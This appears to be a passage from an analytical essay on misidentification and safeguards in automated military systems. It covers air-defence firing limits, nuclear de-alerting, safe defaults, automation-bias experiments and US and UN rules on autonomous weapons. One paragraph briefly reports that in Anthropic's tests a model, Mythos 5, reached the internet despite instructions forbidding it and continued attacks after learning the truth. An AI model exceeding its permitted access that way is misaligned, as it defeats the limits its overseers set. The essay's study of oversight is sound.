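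JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the manufacturer credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths have come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these.

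The 98% figure describes what the system can do, and there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, while the system has saved roughly one F-16 a year since 2014. The two rates are hard to compare because the Air Force fitted the system gradually and its fleet has changed. The totals also leave out false fly-ups and any crashes that happened despite the system. The most convincing cases involve unconscious pilots, who could not have started a recovery themselves. Popular Science describes two over Nevada in about six months. The US Navy now plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports.

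### Committing in stages

Designers can allow a system to act on weak evidence when the action is easily reversed, such as a fighter climbing, and require separate, stronger evidence for actions that are not, such as an air-defense battery firing at what could be an airliner.

| Stage | Evidence required | Action allowed | Can the crew undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several readings that form a steady track | Alert the crew, point a camera | Yes |
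| Identification | Evidence of what the object is, from a source other than the track | Radio a warning, assign a weapon | Mostly |
| Firing | Evidence of a present threat, and proof that the IFF equipment works | Launch one missile | Only for a few seconds |
| Missile in flight | New readings that still support the decision | Continue or abort | Not after it hits |

Each stage of a decision has to add a new check. In Kuwait in 2003, a Tornado was mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew used that label both to identify the aircraft and to authorize firing, so one error passed two stages. Reversible steps can also be dangerous, since Soviet officers might have reacted when US bomber crews started their engines in 1980.

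Some air defence missiles can destroy themselves on command. A missile flying at 1,000 m/s takes 20 seconds to reach a target 20 km away, so the crew has at most 20 seconds to notice that the target is mistaken and send the command. This safeguard fails if nobody sends the command, as happened on *Gettysburg*. Designers could instead make the missile abort unless the crew keeps confirming the target, but an enemy could protect its own missiles by jamming the link.

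Nuclear bombers can turn back after take-off, but deployed nuclear missiles cannot be called off once launched, partly because an enemy who obtained a self-destruct code could use it to defeat a real launch. All the safeguards against launching these missiles by mistake therefore have to come before launch.

### Limits on area, time and number

The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commanders intend. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get input from its operator. The clause leaves the specific limits to commanders. Scharre (2023) notes that the earlier version limited only time.

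Limiting the area a drone searches and the time it spends searching reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. A drone that searches 100 km² for an hour covers 10 times the area for 6 times as long as one that searches 10 km² for ten minutes. If civilians are spread evenly, it will have about 60 times as many opportunities to mistake one for a target.

Some limits depend less on the state estimate than others. A geographic limit depends on it heavily, because a drone with a false GPS position can leave its permitted area without detecting the error. A time limit needs only a clock, and even the Patriot's faulty clock at Dhahran lost a third of a second in 100 hours. A limit on the number of missiles fired needs only a counter, which still works when the system's estimate of what is in the air is badly wrong.

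A safe return corridor is a strip of airspace where a battery may not fire without extra evidence. It can protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed, but a damaged aircraft may be unable to stay inside it, and an enemy may discover the route. The corridor also depends on the battery knowing its own orientation. On the misaligned Tor-M1 near Tehran, a corridor would have appeared 105° away from its true direction. Shootdowns that a corridor prevents usually leave no record, so its benefit is hard to measure.

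### What a firing limit costs

Suppose a battery fires one missile at each object it classifies as a threat, and each shot has an 80% chance of hitting. On a night with a fault, the battery classifies all ten returning friendly aircraft as missiles. On a night with a real attack, the enemy sends one missile with 50% probability, two with 30% and four with 20%. The designers can make the battery stop after a set number of shots until a person has checked it. In the table, nobody completes this check in time.

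| Firing limit | Friendly aircraft lost on a faulty night | Chance that at least one enemy missile gets through an attack | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 33% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 33% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 41% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 60% | 1.10 |

In this example, a limit of four saves almost five aircraft on a faulty night and lets no extra missiles through, because no attack is larger than four. Cutting the limit to two saves another 1.6 aircraft but lets through an extra 0.32 missiles per attack. If faulty nights and attacks are equally common, the tighter limit is worthwhile unless a missile getting through is more than five times as bad as losing an aircraft.

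A faster check would improve this trade-off, since the battery could resume firing during a real attack. An enemy who learned of the limit could make the trade-off worse by sending cheap decoys first to use up the permitted shots. The figures are illustrative, and the few known shootdowns vary too much for real figures to be estimated from them.

### Taking nuclear forces off high alert

De-alerting means making nuclear weapons physically slower to launch, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. This gives leaders time to find out that an alarm is false. Barrett and colleagues assumed that recognising a false alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average. On that assumption, only about one false alarm in 28 million would still be unresolved after a launch delay of one hour. Nobody can verify such a small figure, and an unusual fault could take much longer to recognise, but the gain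 over a decision time of a few minutes is very large.

One objection to de-alerting is that it invites attack. An enemy might destroy the missiles before their owner could make them ready, and a country that fears this may be more willing to strike first. The danger is smaller for a country with submarines at sea that can retaliate even if its land-based missiles are destroyed. It grows with the number of warheads the enemy has available for a first strike. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that once the New START treaty expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could deploy hundreds more nuclear weapons within weeks.

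Critics also fear a race to re-alert. In a crisis, each country might ready its missiles for fear that the other would finish first, and each would see the other's precautions as preparation for war. Each would have to estimate how soon the other could launch, which is a hidden state. A false alarm could start the race, and a missed detection could leave one country exposed. Inspections would reduce the danger, as would making the steps to re-alert take equally long on both sides, but missiles on submarines are hard to inspect without revealing where the submarines are.

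In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen and McKinzie (2013) conclude that de-alerting is feasible and can be stable. They argue that forces are now on alert because other forces are, and they consider the fear of instability a relic of Cold War thinking. That fear may still be justified, because countries could race to put forces back on alert whenever being ready first is an advantage. De-alerting is therefore most convincing for countries that keep enough survivable weapons to make that advantage small.

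In 1991, the United States took its bombers and some of its missiles off alert, the Soviet Union responded in kind, and no race followed. But the Cold War was ending, so this is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues used a model to calculate the benefits of lower alert levels, and nobody has measured those benefits.

### Choosing a safe default

A system that no longer trusts its estimate still has to do something, and doing nothing can also cause harm.

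| System | Usual default | Where it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake to a stop | On a railway crossing or in fast traffic |
| Aircraft | Fly steadily or circle, and alert the pilot | Near a mountain, or with an unconscious pilot |
| Air defence battery | Hold fire and look again | During a real attack |
| Software agent | Pause and change nothing | Halfway through a change, or while running equipment |

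A car can stop by default, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can circle in airspace known to be clear. Either default is safe only in a suitable place, so the vehicle still needs a rough estimate of where it is. The Cruise taxi pulled over because its software had misjudged both the collision and the lane. Designers can make a default more robust by choosing one that needs little information or by keeping a recent escape route ready. For example, a car could store a path to a clear stretch of road and follow it for a few seconds if its sensors failed.

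An air defence crew that is holding fire can still sound an alarm, send people to shelter and ask another unit what it sees. These steps help in a real attack and do little harm in a false alarm. If the battery's IFF fails, so that a missing reply is no longer evidence that an aircraft is hostile, the default should shift towards holding fire. The crew then has to restore IFF quickly, because otherwise an enemy could stop the battery from firing just by jamming its IFF.

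A software agent can usually pause with less harm than a vehicle can, but if it stops halfway through moving customer records, some may exist twice and others not at all. Databases address this with transactions, which either complete a whole group of changes or undo them all. Engineers can also have the agent work on a copy, and can delay permanent deletion for a few days. These measures don't help with actions that have effects outside the system, such as sending an email or publishing a malicious package that others then download.

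Those actions need limits that do not depend on what the agent believes. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions ruled out internet access, but the network did not block it. Blocking the connection would have stopped the attacks whether the model was mistaken about its targets or continued after learning the truth, as Mythos 5 did in the replays. It would also have stopped legitimate online research, and the published incidents do not show how much useful work such restrictions prevent.

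## Human review and the rules that require it

Many safety rules require a person to check a system's estimate before the system acts. This check helps only if the person is more likely to reject the estimate when it is wrong than when it is right. If a reviewer approves correct and incorrect targets at the same rate, the approved list contains the same share of mistakes as the original list.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them mislabelled. A reviewer with independent evidence rejects 80% of the mislabelled targets and 5% of the correctly labelled ones. A reviewer who sees only the program's summary can't tell the two groups apart and rejects 5% of each.

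| Review | Mislabelled targets approved | Sound targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Summary only | 48 | 48 |
| Independent evidence on every target | 10 | 48 |
| Independent evidence, but time to check only one target in five | 42 | 10 |

The summary adds little to the recommendation because both come from the same estimate. A summary based on a wrong label looks as coherent as one based on a correct label, unless the error makes the target look implausible.

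### What a reviewer needs

Evidence from outside the machine matters most to human reviewers. Stanislav Petrov had his own idea of what an American first strike would look like, and officials called off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship after tracing the claim to a chatbot. Reviewers also need time to use this evidence, as the last row of the table shows.

A competent reviewer knows how the system fails, as well as how to operate it. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their software but not to recognise its false alarms. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and approving is easier than refusing if they have to justify every refusal but no approvals.

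The display should show how uncertain an estimate is and how old its evidence is, which the Minab target record did not. But the display can only show the uncertainty the system has calculated. If a filter's variance were set too low, the display would understate the uncertainty, and the reviewer would have no reason to look further.

### Early experiments on automation bias

Psychologists studied these problems in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges, some with a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Students with the aid also often followed its instructions when the gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

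Researchers call the first mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. Mosier and colleagues found both among professional pilots in 1998. Some pilots later remembered seeing supporting evidence that the simulator had never shown them, so a reviewer's report of having checked is not reliable proof that they did.

More accurate machines can make this worse, because someone who has seen many correct labels has little reason to examine the next one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

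### AI advice in identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right was random.

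People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser was supposedly well tested. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most.

This result measures reliance rather than error, because half the advice was right and changing an answer was often sensible. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

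In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the modelled chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public sample.

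The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public sample changed theirs almost equally often for both.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from military training. The cadets scored 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the model adjusts for this. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public, by which time far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

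They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison is doubtful. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, but only about half of those, or 258 for the cadets, would have had correct advice. The cadets supposedly rejected correct advice in 229 of these. People who were right 77% of the time in practice could not have disagreed with correct advice that often, so the count probably includes many rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

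### Random advice about whom to attack

People resisted bad advice much less in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, participants judged whether the people in a simulation were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, no better than guessing, according to *Study*, a summary from UC Merced, where Holbrook works.

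Participants had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Interviews suggested that they took the task seriously, but bad advice still influenced them. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

The contrast with the cadets may be related to what each group could check. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while those judging enemies and civilians had little except their memory of an uncertain image. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different people and tasks, but it is consistent with the importance of independent evidence.

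*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice, is more reassuring. People making simulated military decisions often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. But people seldom describe their own decisions that way, and someone who doubts a machine's understanding of morality may still trust its identification of a target.

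### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that explanations, an obvious way to improve human review, can persuade people without helping them judge the AI's answers. Among participants new to AI, those who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The gap was larger for people with experience of AI, at 51.1% and 36.9%, but they still distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

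In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. People had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Soldiers under pressure may therefore look for ways around such designs.

In the aircraft and threat experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Operators who see the machine's label before anything else may rely on it even more than these results suggest.

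In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the AI explained why its answer might be right when the user's trust was low, and why it might be wrong when trust was high. This cut misplaced reliance by up to 38% in tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forcing users to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance. Neither group was choosing targets, though, and pausing is riskier when a missile is approaching.

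In Mosier's 1998 study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The same researchers later found that two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as pilots alone, probably because both crew members were looking at the same display.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, is the main US rule on autonomous weapons. It requires the weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft experiments, directed a Pentagon policy office when the revision came out. He told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

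The directive addresses wrong estimates by requiring developers to test weapons in realistic conditions and limit the chance of an unintended engagement, meaning an attack that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. These requirements cover misidentification, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

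Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review but must still be tested. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time to respond, but it covers weapons much like those that have shot down friendly aircraft.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in an emergency. A legislative provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days. That would help lawmakers oversee waivers, but the weapon could already be in use by the time they heard about it.

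### A directive under revision

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Press coverage of a hearing on 16 September still treated the 2023 version as current.

NSPM-11 also calls for testing AI systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Commanders remain personally accountable for their obligations, as Small Wars Journal (2026) notes. Accountability may encourage checking, as it did among the pilots, but it can't make up for evidence or time that the system does not provide.

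NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety procedures and human input. Human input could be reduced without new hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep a person in the process.

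A larger gap is software that recommends targets to people. The directive covers weapon systems, so a planning tool such as Maven probably falls outside it, even though a wrong recommendation can lead to the same deaths. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The testing rules would then cover the target database and the software that reads it, where the error at Minab arose.

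### Pressure to move faster

Other Pentagon documents from 2026 put more emphasis on speed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January, calls for using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and says that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The strategy is a plan for adopting AI and adds no specific test for misidentification.

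In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes a passage in the doctrine about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas under current practice a human initiates them. The doctrine also includes a warning that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but it leaves the ethical guidelines for others to write.

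A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of present practice; the disputed passage is about the future. But a person who only monitors has to notice an error and step in before the system acts, and the early experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing what an automated aid has missed.

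In September, Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The armed forces may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

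Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because drones have killed soldiers at poorly defended bases. But a detector that works well at a remote base may give many more false alarms near a civilian airport, where harmless aircraft are more common. The order guards against this only if officials count a new location as a material change.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. The US nuclear policy review of 2022 had gone further by calling for a human in the loop for actions critical to informing such a decision as well as executing it.

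The word "informing" matters because a false alarm causes harm before anyone gives an order. But an officer could satisfy the wording by passing on a machine's warning without checking it. Neither text sets a test for false alarms or specifies what evidence the officer must have.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings that inform that decision.

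### The United Nations talks

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These include verifying targets and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. People are responsible for these duties, but the law does not specify how much of the checking a machine may do.

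Governments have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

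Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a treaty. US reluctance is partly about competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some senior US leaders think the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do.

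The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover some estimation errors, but a weapon can also misidentify the same object the same way every time.

Draft text from May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a similar aim in a non-binding declaration on military AI. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing and for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended.

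| Rule or statement | Testing against misidentification | A means of stopping the system | A human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, as part of preventing unintended engagements | Yes | Appropriate judgement, but not approval of each attack |
| January 2026 AI strategy | No specific test | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| US law on AI and nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes, in carrying out the president's decision |
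| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes, over nuclear use |
| Laws of war | Duty to verify targets, but no set test | Duty to cancel a mistaken attack | Duties fall on people |
| Declaration on military AI (not binding) | General testing | Yes | Training against automation bias |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

The nuclear rules require only a human decision, although a nuclear mistake would do the most harm. This may be partly because governments keep secret how they test their warning systems.

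### Is approval at machine speed real?

Critics say a person who approves targets as fast as a machine proposes them is not really deciding. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing in Washington said human approval may not be enough to keep control. Defenders answer that people also misidentify targets, and that faster systems can save lives by stopping attacks sooner.

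The experiments support part of each case. Participants in the threat study were wrong about 30% of the time before they heard any advice, and even the cadets missed 23% of the practice aircraft with no time limit. A machine that was right 90% of the time would do better than either group. People can also distrust a good machine. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm outperform them.

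Kahn and colleagues cite USS *Vincennes* as a deadly case of this, writing that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. That overstates the evidence, because the aircraft's transponder code did not prove that it was civilian. But the crew disregarded accurate data, so the case is still evidence against the assumption that human judgement is always the safer part of a system.

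The threat study is the critics' strongest evidence, because random advice wiped out whatever skill people had. But none of these experiments tested trained officers approving hundreds of targets with software that is usually right. The cadets had a low rate of following wrong advice, but they judged only ten aircraft in a single sitting, and the advice was wrong half the time. They might be less careful with a more accurate system.

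Kahn and colleagues also report that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each has 100 times as many to check.

### What a veto is worth

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer who can only block an attack. Suppose a machine correctly identifies 90% of both friendly and hostile aircraft. A reviewer judges the same aircraft and is right 77% of the time, like the cadets in practice. When the two disagree, the reviewer switches to the machine's answer 10% of the time if the machine is wrong and 50% of the time if it is right. The 10% is a rough estimate from the cadets' results, and the 50% is an assumption. The system fires only if the machine identifies the aircraft as hostile and the reviewer's final answer is the same.

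| Who decides | Friendly aircraft attacked | Hostile aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10% | 90% |
| Reviewer alone | 23% | 77% |
| Machine, with a reviewer who looks at the aircraft | 3% | 80% |
| Machine, with a reviewer who sees only its summary and rejects 10% of everything | 9% | 81% |

A reviewer who is much less accurate than the machine still prevents about seven in ten of its attacks on friendly aircraft, if their mistakes are unrelated. A reviewer who sees only a summary lets nearly as many hostile aircraft escape as the first reviewer does, but protects hardly any friendly ones.

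The value of the veto depends on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so protecting 7% of the friendly aircraft would easily have justified letting through an extra 10% of the missiles. During a massed missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, the same veto would mostly lead to more deaths. The case for fast systems is therefore strongest in close defence against missiles and weakest in planned strikes on buildings, where a delay of an hour seldom matters.

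Armed forces could measure how well their reviewers catch errors by adding a few targets known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The test targets would have to stay completely separate from live operations, because the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 also came from a test.
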